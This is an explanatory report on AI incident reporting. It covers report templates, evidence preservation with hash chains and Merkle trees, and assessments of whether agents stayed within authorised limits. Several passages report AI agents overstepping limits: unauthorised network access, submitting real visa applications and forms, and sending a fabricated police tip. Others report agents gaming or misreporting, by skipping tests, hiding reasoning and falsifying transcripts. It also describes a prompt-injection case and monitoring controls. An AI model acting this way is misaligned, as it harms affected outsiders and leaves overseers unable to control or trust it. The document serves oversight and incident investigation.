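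When a company says it has found no sign of harm, as OpenAI told Services Australia, its report should state what staff searched, for which dates, and what they still have to search. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether "no evidence of access" means that the company checked complete network logs for the whole period or that it has not yet looked.

### Cause, actions and confidence

The cause of an incident is seldom clear early on, so Sidhu and colleagues ask the reporter to describe the observable behaviour first, without explaining its cause. Suspected causes go in a later field, with prompts such as a data issue, a model issue, user behaviour or the deployment context. The Commission's draft puts what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause in one box, so a reporter can easily present a guess as fact.

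Guesses about what caused an AI system's behaviour are often wrong, because several changes can interact. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe how an OpenAI update in April 2025 made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause it. A report that blamed any one of these changes on the first day would probably have misled the authority.

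The entry on actions should separate what the company has done from what it plans to do. "We have improved our safeguards" could describe either. Under the Code, the report also covers what the company recommends that the authority do, which is valuable if other people are still exposed. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has no dedicated field for the response. That may suit a research database, but an authority trying to limit the damage would have to ask the company about its response.

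Sidhu and colleagues attach three boxes, *known*, *estimated* and *unknown*, to dates, numbers of people and economic damage to show how certain each entry is. The Code similarly accepts best approximations for dates and, as act legal explains, requires the company to record that information is missing. The Commission's draft covers uncertainty only in general statements about the whole report: the signatory affirms that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge, and a disclaimer adds that submitting the form is not a conclusion that its content is complete or accurate. These statements protect the signatory but don't show the authority which figures it can rely on.

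The three labels work best with a reason. "Estimated: 400 to 600 people, from the number of emails sent" is more useful than "estimated: 500". An "unknown" should come with the step that would settle it, such as getting a log that staff have requested from a supplier.

These labels are part of a wider set of five principles that Sidhu and colleagues propose for incident reports:

- *Iterative*: each report states whether it is initial, follow-up or final, and an identification number links reports on the same incident.
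- *Pragmatic*: the initial report asks only for what a reporter can reasonably provide, such as the system, its use, the main types of harm, a rough measure of the harm and suspected causes.
- *Epistemically transparent*: the reporter marks entries as known, estimated or unknown.
- *Unambiguous*: questions are precise, and suggest what to consider.
- *Analysable*: software can read the reports, so researchers can classify and compare them later.

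The EU's two forms follow these principles unevenly. The draft for high-risk systems has boxes for initial, follow-up and final reports, and for the incident's reference number. The form for general-purpose models apparently has no clear field for the stage of the report, which act legal criticises because the Code requires reports in stages.

### What agents add

A chatbot's faulty answer may involve only one question and one reply, but an agent can take hundreds of steps before anything visibly goes wrong, and the mistake that matters may be near the beginning. Pustozerova and colleagues argue that a report should therefore describe the agent's *trajectory*, the whole sequence of steps that led to the incident. Because an agent combines tools, data and other agents as it works, the conditions that led to an incident may never have existed in testing.

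Ezell and colleagues group the possible causes into three kinds, borrowing from methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and its *scaffolding*, the code that connects the model to its tools. *Contextual factors* come from the task and its surroundings, such as an unclear instruction or a malicious web page. *Cognitive errors* are failures in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did.

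One incident can have several causes. Suppose a prompt injection on a web page leads an agent to send a user's private data to a stranger. The page contained an attack, the developer had not screened incoming text well enough, and the agent treated the attacker's text as a legitimate request. A report that mentions only the web page would lead people to block that page and leave the agent just as vulnerable to attacks on other pages.

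To find out which factors applied, investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry, add several things to record:

- what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, because an attacker may have planted something there long before the incident;
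- which tasks the agent passed to other agents, and what it trusted them to do;
- how much autonomy the agent used, and how much it could have used;
- which tools it called.

Their paper is about agents that attackers have compromised, but they suggest that the same description could also work for incidents that the agent itself causes, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

Investigators will also want the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. In one OpenAI evaluation, this text clearly showed the agent's plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which penalising models for such thoughts led some to hide the behaviour. A report can quote the chain of thought as evidence of why an agent acted, but should not treat it as proof. If no bad motive appears in the text, that is only weak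 evidence that there was none.

All this material could make a report very long, and it may include personal data, trade secrets and details of an attack that still works. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried about leaks and about attacks on the reporting systems themselves. Ezell and colleagues sensibly propose separating what goes into the report from what the company keeps for investigators who ask. The initial report can then state that the memory records exist and how staff have preserved them, with *log hashes* as fingerprints, without including the records themselves. Both papers make a good case for what to record, but their proposals are based on expert judgement and on practice elsewhere, and they don't show how much each extra field would help an investigator.

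### The forms already in use

Longpre and colleagues examined 12 of the most prominent reporting systems. These belong to AI companies, incident databases, the OECD and organisations that coordinate the repair of software flaws. The researchers compared the forms by scope, categories, sharing rules and information collected. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some were security researchers, who tested a prototype by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

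The forms vary greatly in length. The table lists a selection, with the researchers' count of the kinds of information each form covers. Some counts are ranges because the form adds or drops questions depending on earlier answers.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security flaws (through Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
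| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| OECD | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

Only three of the 12 forms let people report anonymously. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight of the organisations coordinate with others after receiving a report. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies may have to fill in several forms, each with different questions.

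A form with more fields doesn't always cover more kinds of information. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53 fields but covers fewer kinds than the OECD's form, which has 29. On FLARE-AI, the researchers' own form, people first select the type of problem they are reporting and then see only the questions relevant to it. FLARE-AI ranks first in the comparison, but the researchers chose the criteria, so the comparison isn't neutral. They also audited only what information the forms request, not how well people answer.

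Most of these forms are for outsiders who report voluntarily and may give up if the form is too long. A developer with a legal duty to report can't give up, so the authority can ask it for more. The researchers found that experts who file reports wanted few questions, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to decide what to do first. This disagreement applies to both voluntary and mandatory reports.

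### An invented example: 14 real orders

Suppose a company is testing an agent that buys office supplies. The agent is meant to use a mock purchasing website, but it places 14 orders with real suppliers. This example and its figures are invented. Nobody was hurt and the sums are small, so no law discussed so far would clearly require a report, but the company reports voluntarily. It files an initial report on the day it finds out and a follow-up a week later.

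| Field | Initial report | Follow-up report |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent placed 14 real orders during a test (known: suppliers' confirmations) | No change |
| Start | 2 November, 22:40 (estimated: test machine's log, time zone not confirmed) | 2 November, 21:40 UTC (known: suppliers' servers; the log used Central European Time) |
| Detection | 3 November, 08:15 UTC (known: an employee in finance saw the charges) | No change |
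| Containment | 3 November, 08:52 UTC (known: an engineer stopped the agent and blocked its payment account) | No change |
| Filing | 3 November, 16:30 UTC (automatic) | 10 November, 15:00 UTC (automatic) |
| System | Model version 2.3 (estimated: test plan). Tools: browser, email, payment account (known) | Model version 2.4 (known: server record). The test software loads the newest version |
| Who was affected | Three suppliers (known). Personal data: unknown; staff have still to read the order notes | Three suppliers, and two employees whose phone numbers the agent put in the order notes (known) |
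| Actual harm | Charges of €5,500 to €6,500 (estimated). Suppliers may accept cancellation (unknown) | Charges of €5,870 (known). Suppliers cancelled nine orders and refunded €4,610; five orders worth €1,260 had shipped |
| Potential harm | The account allowed spending of up to €50,000 (known) | No change |
| Suspected cause | The agent ignored an instruction to use the mock website (estimated) | An engineer had entered the real website's address in the test settings, and the agent used it as instructed (known) |
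| Actions | Stopped all tests of this agent; asked suppliers to cancel | Removed real payment details from all test machines; told the two employees |
| Next report | 10 November | Final report on 1 December |

The initial report would also list the log files staff had preserved and say whether the agent had stayed within its *operating envelope*, the limits on what it was authorised to do.

The follow-up corrects the time of the first order by an hour. The agent had gone unnoticed for 10 hours and 35 minutes, rather than the 9 hours and 35 minutes that the initial figures would give if the log were in UTC. The follow-up also gives a new version number, without which others using the model might check the wrong release.

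The change in the suspected cause matters most. On the first day, the agent appeared to have disobeyed, so the obvious people to warn were other users of the model. A week later, the evidence pointed to the test settings, so the people to warn were engineers with similar test machines. The change also affects whether the event counts as a control incident under the federal guidance, because the agent may have done only what it was told to do.

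The company could instead have written, "On 2 November, our agent ignored its instructions and placed unauthorised orders. We have fully resolved the issue, and no personal data was affected." But staff had not established the cause, five orders were already on their way, and nobody had read the order notes. The company would have had to retract nearly all of this shorter, more competent-sounding report, and the authority would have had good reason to doubt the next one.

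The follow-up report should leave the original entries visible and put the corrections beside them. If the company overwrote its first answers, the authority could not see what the company believed when it decided how to respond initially to the incident.

### How much to ask for on the first day

According to act legal, the Commission wants detail early because information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered and easily lost or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues add that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports. An authority that asks only "what happened?" may get a vague answer and have to ask again.

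But this is mainly an argument for preserving evidence early. A company can preserve its logs within an hour without understanding them. If the form requires a root cause on the same day, engineers will be writing an explanation when they could be checking whether the agent is still running. The explanation may also be wrong, and a company that has given it to a regulator in writing has some reason to defend it.

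The Code of Practice divides the required information quite well between the initial report and later ones. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence, the response and any recommendation to the authority. The root cause analysis can come later, as can patterns in the company's monitoring that may be connected, such as earlier near misses. Only the chain of events seems too much to expect in a first report about an agent, unless the authority accepts gaps in it. OECD-style categories of cause would fit better in a follow-up report, when there is evidence for choosing between them.

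If a form accepts "unknown" as an answer, a company can also use it to withhold awkward information, and an authority may struggle to prove that someone at the company knew more. The Commission's draft partly addresses this by having the company state which further investigations it plans and when it will send the next report. If a field is still unknown after the investigation meant to settle it, the authority can ask why.

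The same draft lets a company close a case as "Final (Non-reportable incident)", with its reasons. This should make early reporting less daunting, since a company can report a suspicion and later show that it was wrong. It also gives the authority a record of borderline events that it would otherwise never see.

California's four items would make a reasonable first notice if the law required a fuller report later. SB 53 allows a developer to amend its report when it learns more, but does not require it to. The state could therefore receive a date, a reason and a short statement, and have no right under that provision to a corrected version.

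## How logs are preserved and proved unaltered

A company can fill the gaps in an initial report only if the evidence still exists, and engineers who rush to wipe the machine on which an agent misbehaved may destroy the best record of what it did. Even if the logs survive, the company usually holds the only copy and may have a lot to lose from their contents. An authority that reads the logs months later therefore needs a way to check that nobody has edited them since they were recorded.

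### The records that reconstruct an incident

For an agent, the central record is the *transcript*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the log containing the initial task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Investigators also need records from outside the agent, and they sometimes need the model itself.

The table lists the evidence that Practice 5 of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) asks developers to keep, according to National Law Review's summary. A *sandbox* is the closed environment in which a developer runs an agent, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved partway through training.

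| Record | What it can show | Does the US guidance ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What people and software told the agent, and how it answered | By implication: logs must be sufficient to reconstruct the agent's trajectory |
| Reasoning traces | How the agent worked through the task | Yes, in tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs |
| Tool calls | What the agent did | Yes, in the same logs |
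| Rejected actions and tool calls | What the agent tried to do | Yes, as far as the investigation needs them |
| Network and sandbox logs | Which systems the agent reached, and what happened on its own machine | Yes, as far as the investigation needs them |
| Model weights and checkpoints | Exactly which model acted | Yes, as far as the investigation needs them |
| Environments | The software, files and settings around the agent | Yes, as far as the investigation needs them |

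Rejected tool calls are worth keeping even though they had no effect. Without them, an agent that tried 40 forbidden actions before one worked may look the same as an agent that made a single mistake.

Prompts are hard to preserve because the software around an agent shortens or summarises the earlier part of a long task to fit the model's input limit. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, points out that rerunning the full transcript will not reproduce the agent's action, because the model never received all of it. Most teams log only what is new at each step. The blog advises them to store exactly what the software sent to the model, even though this takes up much more space.

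Suppose a developer tells an agent at the start to use only a mock website, but by step 200 the software has summarised the earlier text and left that instruction out. In the full transcript, the agent seems to have disobeyed, but the text it received at step 200 would show that it no longer had the instruction.

Saving the weights matters most for incidents during training, because training keeps changing the model. Unless staff save a checkpoint, the model that misbehaved may no longer exist two days later. With a checkpoint and a copy of the environment, investigators can rerun the task, but the model may behave differently. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop saw this variation as an obstacle to forensic work. Good behavior in a rerun is weak evidence that the model behaved well the first time, so a checkpoint can't replace the logs.

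Some good safety measures also destroy evidence. The federal practices recommend single-use machines for agents and tell operators to rebuild any environment an agent has compromised. Staff therefore need to stop the agent, copy the machine and its logs, and only then rebuild.

A deployer may need evidence that another company holds. ExecutiveGov lists model providers, resellers and cloud companies among those that may control the technical records. Workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence. A hospital that buys an AI system through a reseller would do well to agree on these terms before it signs, since it will have little bargaining power during an incident.

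Even a large set of records can have gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study of the Hugging Face breach by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts after the investigators noted that theirs was incomplete. A small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of the messages. The three investigators could not read all the material in their six days on site, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. The federal practices advise having humans verify the key facts and cross-checking with models from a different family.

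### Hashes and hash chains

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces a code of 64 characters, however long the file is. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a very different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

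Nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a company gives an authority the hash of a log in November and the log itself in March, the authority can calculate the log's hash itself. If the two hashes match, no character in the log has changed since November.

Even an accidental change to a log file changes its hash. If someone opens the log in a spreadsheet and saves it with the dates in another format, for example, the hash will no longer match. Staff should therefore hash the original file, set it aside and work on a copy.

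A log also keeps growing, and a single hash covers only what was in the file at that moment. A *hash chain* deals with this by linking each entry to the ones before it. The computer hashes the first entry. It then hashes the second entry together with the first hash, the third entry together with the second hash, and so on:

- hash 1 = H(entry 1)
- hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)
- hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

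H stands for the hash calculation. Each hash depends on its own entry and every earlier one, so deleting or rewriting entry 2 changes hash 2 and every hash after it. Anyone who has kept the latest hash can detect the change.

The chain is awkward for checking a single entry. To check entry 2 against the final hash, the authority also needs every later entry. In a long log, that could mean tens of thousands of entries, some containing private information.

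### A worked example with eight entries

A *Merkle tree* makes it possible to check one entry without seeing the others. In the invented case of the agent that bought real office supplies, suppose eight log entries cover the first order:

1. The agent receives its instructions.
2. It opens a supplier's website.
3. It searches for printer paper.
4. It puts the paper in the basket.
5. It writes an employee's phone number in the order notes.
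6. It places the order.
7. It receives the supplier's confirmation.
8. It starts looking for the next item.

The computer hashes each entry separately, giving H1 to H8. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, giving H12, H34, H56 and H78. It does the same with these to get H1234 and H5678, then with those two to get a single value, the *root*. The company puts the root, which is 64 characters long, in its initial report. The authority can't read anything about the order from the root.

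Three weeks later, the authority asks for proof that the log recorded the order at the time. The company sends entry 6 and three other hashes, H5, H78 and H1234, called *sibling hashes*. It also says whether each one goes on the left or the right. The authority then does four calculations:

| Step | The authority hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 6 | H6 |
| 2 | H5 (supplied) and H6 | H56 |
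| 3 | H56 and H78 (supplied) | H5678 |
| 4 | H1234 (supplied) and H5678 | The root |

If the result matches the root in the initial report, entry 6 was in the log when the company calculated that root. If someone had since changed the price in entry 6, the authority would get a different H6 in the first step and the wrong root in the last.

The authority has not seen the other seven entries. The proof also stays short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one sibling hash. Seventeen sibling hashes would be enough for a log of 70,000 entries.

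H5 could expose the phone number in the entry it comes from. Nobody can reverse the calculation, but someone who knew the usual wording of such entries could try every possible phone number until one produced H5. To prevent this, the computer adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and the company keeps that number secret unless it has to show the entry. A whole log file is far too long and varied to guess, so a single hash of the file carries much less risk.

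### Why the hash should leave the company early

Anyone who can rewrite a log can also calculate a new root for it, so the root is good evidence only if someone outside the company's control received it before any dispute began.

The outsider can be a *timestamping service*. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, the company sends the service a hash of the log, and the service adds the time, digitally signs the two together and returns the result. Anyone can later check the signature. The service can't leak the log because it never receives it.

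A timestamp shows that the hash existed by a certain time, but not when the events in the log occurred or what happened to the log before someone hashed it. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare intrusion internally by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. If staff had first hashed the logs that day, the hash could not have shown whether the logs had changed during those 55 days.

A developer can close most of this gap by having software hash the logs every few minutes during a run and send each root hash to an outside service. These hashes are recorded before anyone knows there will be an incident, when nobody has a reason to alter the logs. The root hash in the initial report then provides a second, later check. Even without the earlier hashes, it is useful because it commits the company to one version of the logs before the company has worked out which parts are embarrassing.

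### What a hash cannot prove

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since someone hashed it, but the file could already have been false or incomplete. If an engineer deletes three entries before hashing the file, the remaining entries will still pass the check. Numbering the entries in sequence helps reveal gaps, provided that the person deleting entries can't renumber the rest.

A more unusual danger is that an AI agent may interfere with the record. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. If an agent can write to its own log, hashing that log may just preserve the agent's false account. The federal practices therefore call for operators to make sure agents can't access or interfere with logs and monitoring.

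Records that someone else keeps are the best protection against tampering. When an agent enters another company's system, that system writes its own log, which the agent's developer doesn't control. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar recommends storing such logs out of the agent's reach and treating the agent's statements about itself as claims, not evidence. He also complains that the federal practices cover operators' monitoring of the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but omit the identity systems that record which accounts and permissions an agent used. He seems right, because an agent that acts through a borrowed account leaves traces in those systems, which someone else usually runs.

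In the office supplies case, records on the suppliers' servers showed that the company had misread its own log by an hour. A hash of the company's log would have shown that the entry was unaltered, but it would not have corrected the misreading. An initial report should therefore list any outside records and state whether the company has asked their owners to keep them.

### The "black box" proposal

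*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) combines these techniques in a design for something like an aircraft's flight recorder. Arslan Brömme, an independent researcher, published this draft on 3 September 2026 and cited the Hugging Face breach as his motivation. He did not build the system or measure its speed, cost or security, so the paper contains no evidence that it works in practice.

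In this design, software captures an event, such as a tool call or a human approval, and converts it to a standard format so that any two computers will get the same hash from it. The software then hashes the event and sends the hash to an outside record. A certificate links the hash to details such as the time and type of event. Later, an investigator can hash the stored event again and compare the result with the recorded hash. The sensitive material stays with the company throughout.

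In the paper's example, one agent finds an insecure cloud setting, another recommends a fix, a human approves it and a third agent makes the change. The system hashes six items along the way, including the approval and the exact command. An investigator could then check whether the third agent did what the human approved, and whether the approval came before the change.

Brömme uses a *blockchain* as the outside record, a ledger shared among many computers so that old entries are very hard to rewrite. He accepts that timestamping services and other append-only records could do the same job, under different assumptions about whom to trust. A blockchain seems unnecessary for incident reports, because the authority only needs the hash to be held by somebody the company can't pressure, such as a timestamping service or the authority itself. Hashes from several agents may also reach the blockchain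 in a different order from the events, so Brömme adds sequence numbers and a hash chain.

A more serious problem is that the design depends on choosing in advance which events to record. To limit cost and protect privacy, Brömme would hash risky events such as outside tool calls immediately, and put routine messages into periodic batches. That is sensible for a process with known steps, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on an unauthorised message board, the kind of channel that a list of expected events would leave out. Brömme acknowledges that his system can't recover events it never captured.

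### What the law requires

No AI incident law in force appears to require a log hash. California's SB 53 requires four items in a report and the Code of Practice lists nine, but none of them is a hash. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it does not prescribe a way to prove that the records are unaltered. The "tamper-resistant" logs in the US guidance are voluntary, and hashing is only one way to produce them. A company can still include a root in its description of what happened, at almost no cost.

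The rules on how long to keep logs are also patchy. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. (India's cybersecurity rules require a similar 180 days.) The Digital Omnibus postponed both articles, so the AI Act's minimum won't apply before December 2027. The Code of Practice requires signatories to keep the documentation they gather on serious incidents for at least five years, but it doesn't set a retention period for the ordinary logs in which a company might first find an incident.

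The incidents of 2026 suggest that a short retention period would be a mistake. If Anthropic and OpenAI had deleted their logs after 30 days, neither would still have had the original records when it found the Philadelphia tip, after 72 days, or the Medicare intrusion. The TechRadar article reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Six months would have covered all three, though with only about two months to spare in Google's case. These are only the incidents that companies have found, and others could take a year to surface. A six-month rule would let companies delete the evidence before then.

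GovAI proposes that the law list the data developers must preserve. This would help outside investigators, who now depend on what the developer happened to record and is willing to share. But agents change quickly, so a list written in 2026 might miss data that matters in 2028. The law could instead require developers to preserve enough evidence to reconstruct each step an agent took, and leave the detailed list to guidance that an agency can update.

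NIST may eventually write some of that guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about its Internal Report 8621, lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. According to MeriTalk, this could lead to an update of SP 800-92, NIST's guide to managing logs, to cover the life cycle of models and forensic evidence. The plan sets no deadlines, and the current revision of that guide has been slow. NIST (2023) published a draft in October 2023 and was still working through comments in March 2026. That draft covers only planning, and implementing the technology is outside its scope, according to NIST's *Log Management* page. Developers who want instructions on hashing an agent's logs will probably have to look elsewhere for some time.

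### Keeping evidence and protecting privacy

Agent logs can contain medical questions, passwords, private emails and the names of people who never used the system. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, a principle called *data minimisation*, and to keep it no longer than necessary. Investigators would prefer companies to keep everything, because nobody knows beforehand which entry will matter. MeriTalk reports that participants in the NIST workshop recognised this conflict over prompts, outputs and records of tool use, and National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the two demands before an incident.

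One reasonable compromise is to keep full logs for a limited period, restrict who can read them, and suspend deletion as soon as someone suspects an incident. The period has to be longer than incidents usually take to discover. Logs of training and evaluation runs can be kept longer, because they often contain less personal data than logs of public use and because many recent incidents happened in those runs. But test data isn't always harmless, as the non-public files from the Medicare portal show.

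Hashes can slightly ease the conflict between keeping a log intact and deleting personal data. If a company deletes one person's data from a log, the hash of the whole file changes and the company can no longer prove that the rest is intact. With a Merkle tree, it can delete that person's entry, keep the entry's hash in its place and still prove every other entry. It should also delete the random number it added to the entry before hashing, so that nobody can recover the contents by guessing. Brömme leaves open how his design would handle legal duties to delete data, and the question is harder if the hashes are on a public blockchain, where the company can't remove them. Deletion also limits the investigation, because the authority can see that an entry existed but has to rely on the company's account of what was in it.

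## Whether the system stayed within its authorised limits

A complete and unaltered log can show that an agent submitted a web form at 14:03, but not whether it had permission to. Submitting the form may have been the assigned task or a serious breach. To tell which, an investigator has to know what the operator had authorised before the agent started.

Here, an *envelope assessment* means the part of an incident report that compares what an AI system did with the limits declared before the event (its operating envelope). It describes any gap between the two, including where the system left the envelope. The term has no settled legal definition, and none of the reporting laws described so far uses it. "Envelope" comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads at which it can fly safely.

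### Similar assessments in other rules

Automated driving has the closest equivalent. In its standard J3016, the engineering body SAE International defines a vehicle's *operational design domain* as the conditions for which its maker designed the automated system, such as the type of road, the area, the time of day and the weather. If a driverless taxi designed for dry roads in one city crashes in snow, investigators will want to know why it was operating in those conditions. If it crashes on a dry road, they will look for a fault in the driving system, or in the company's belief that the system could handle that road.

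In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration introduced a crash form that required companies to state whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed to operate in. But the regulator let companies claim the answer as confidential business information, so it is missing from many of the published reports. That would be a bad rule to copy for AI, because outsiders can learn little from an incident if they don't know whether the system was operating within its authorised limits.

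An operational design domain mostly describes a vehicle's surroundings. A car can do only a few things, but an agent with a web browser can email strangers, spend money or file legal documents. The agent's limits therefore have to cover its actions as well.

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's *intended purpose* is the use its developer describes in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising, including the context and conditions of use. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The clinic that used an opening-hours chatbot to sort patients by urgency went outside the intended purpose. If the developer could have predicted this, it was also reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act's postponed rules will require developers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both intended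 use and foreseeable misuse.

These terms mainly concern how people use a system, so they are less useful when a company uses its agent as intended and the agent does something else.

The US federal practices of October 2026 do address that case. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies ask operators to define each agent's intended security boundaries and scope of actions. This advice is part of the practices on detection, since a monitor can't flag a departure from limits that nobody has defined. The agencies also suggest *canaries*, decoys that alert staff when an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't be. According to National Law Review, they want voluntary reports to focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not just on which systems were compromised. This is close to asking for an envelope assessment, but it leaves companies to work out the method.

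### A procedure

The operator should start by listing the limits set out in documents that existed before the event, such as the agent's instructions, its permission settings, the network configuration and any risk assessment done before the run. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* describes an agent's reach by the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The operator also needs to consider the task, the users and the tested capability level, because an agent can go wrong without exceeding its technical reach.

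| Limit | What to establish | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the agent was supposed to do, and where it should have stopped | An agent asked to draft an email also sends it |
| Permissions | Which accounts it could use, and what needed approval | It uses an administrator's account |
| Tools | Which software it could run | It installs a program that staff had not provided |
| Network | Which machines and websites it could reach | It leaves a closed test network |
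| Data | What it could read, change or share | It opens payroll files while fixing a printer |
| Users | Who could give it instructions, and for whom it could act | It follows an order from an outsider |
| Tested capability level | How long, difficult or independent a task the developer had tested it for | Staff leave an agent tested on one-hour tasks running for three days |

The operator then records four things about each limit:

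1. Whether the agent kept the limit or breached it, or whether this is still unknown.
2. Whether the limit was explicit or implied.
3. Whether a technical control enforced it or someone had only stated it.
4. If the agent breached it, whether anyone had instructed it to.

The answer will often be "unknown" at first, and sometimes it will stay unknown. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the AI Act's logging rules do not require specific fields for tool calls, for what an agent writes to its memory or for tasks it passes to other agents. A company could comply with those rules and still be unable to tell whether its agent had used a forbidden tool.

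Each limit should be considered separately because an agent can stay within one and breach another. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so someone checking only whether it was allowed online would have found nothing wrong. But in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

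A limit can also exist only in the instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that the tests were offline simulations, but no working control enforced this network limit.

The fourth item distinguishes an agent that exceeded its limits on its own from one that was following an instruction. If the instruction came from an attacker, the event is not a control incident under the federal definition, but the envelope assessment should still record the breach, because the agent exceeded its limits and the people affected need to know.

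### The visa applications

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several cases in which Claude had gone further than the company intended. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

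Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. The State Department said that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications on the department's live website (PJ Media, *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers*, 2026). Officials processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the practice form and the visa applications as one episode and adds that the applications were incomplete. They probably are one episode, though it is less clear that all 20 applications were submitted in the same way.

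Sources also disagree on the dates. PJ Media puts one application in May 2026 and the other 19 in August 2025. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts them all in 2026, with one in May and the rest in August. If HuffPost is right, the other 19 came about three months after the first, and after Anthropic had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, so catching the first might have prevented the rest.

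Based on these accounts, an envelope assessment would look something like this:

| Limit | Result | Explicit or implied; enforced or stated | What Anthropic could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: complete the practice form | Breached | Apparently explicit; stated only | The exact instructions |
| Permissions: no authority to apply for a visa | Breached | At least implied; not enforced | Whether the instructions mentioned real submissions |
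| Tools | Unknown | Unknown | The tools provided, and a record of those used |
| Network | Unknown | Unknown; no control blocked the live site | Whether the test was supposed to have internet access |
| Data | Unknown | Unknown | Whose details, if anyone's, the model entered |
| Users | Kept | Implied by the internal test | Confirmation that no outsider gave instructions |
| Tested capability level | Unknown | Unknown | What the company had tested this model for |

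Nobody seems to have told the model to use the real form, so both breaches were uninstructed. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident. The main doubt is whether the actions were "significant", as the federal definition requires. Twenty incomplete applications did little damage, but the definition doesn't require harm to outsiders, and applying to a government for visas is a serious act even if no visa is issued.

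The table also helps assess public claims about the case. According to HuffPost, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, described the incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. Anthropic emphasised that they had minimal real-world impact. The assessment supports "unauthorised" but can't establish fraud, which depends on an intention to deceive. The size of the impact has no bearing on whether the model stayed within its limits.

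### Wrong limits or failed enforcement

If a system causes harm while staying within its authorised limits, the limits were wrong, because the operator had authorised the behaviour that did the damage, and the operator has to redraw them. If the system causes harm while outside its limits, enforcement failed, and the operator has to strengthen the controls.

Two of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October involve the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but need different fixes. In one evaluation, the company asked the model to stop before the final submission of a form. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted the form several times, expecting another confirmation page. The limit was explicit and sensible, but the instruction was the only safeguard.

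In the other case, the model sent the fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police while working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. The model therefore stayed within the explicit limits that the company has described, but those limits were wrong. The previous case suggests that adding a written rule against submitting forms would not be enough. A control that blocks submissions to live websites would have prevented both incidents.

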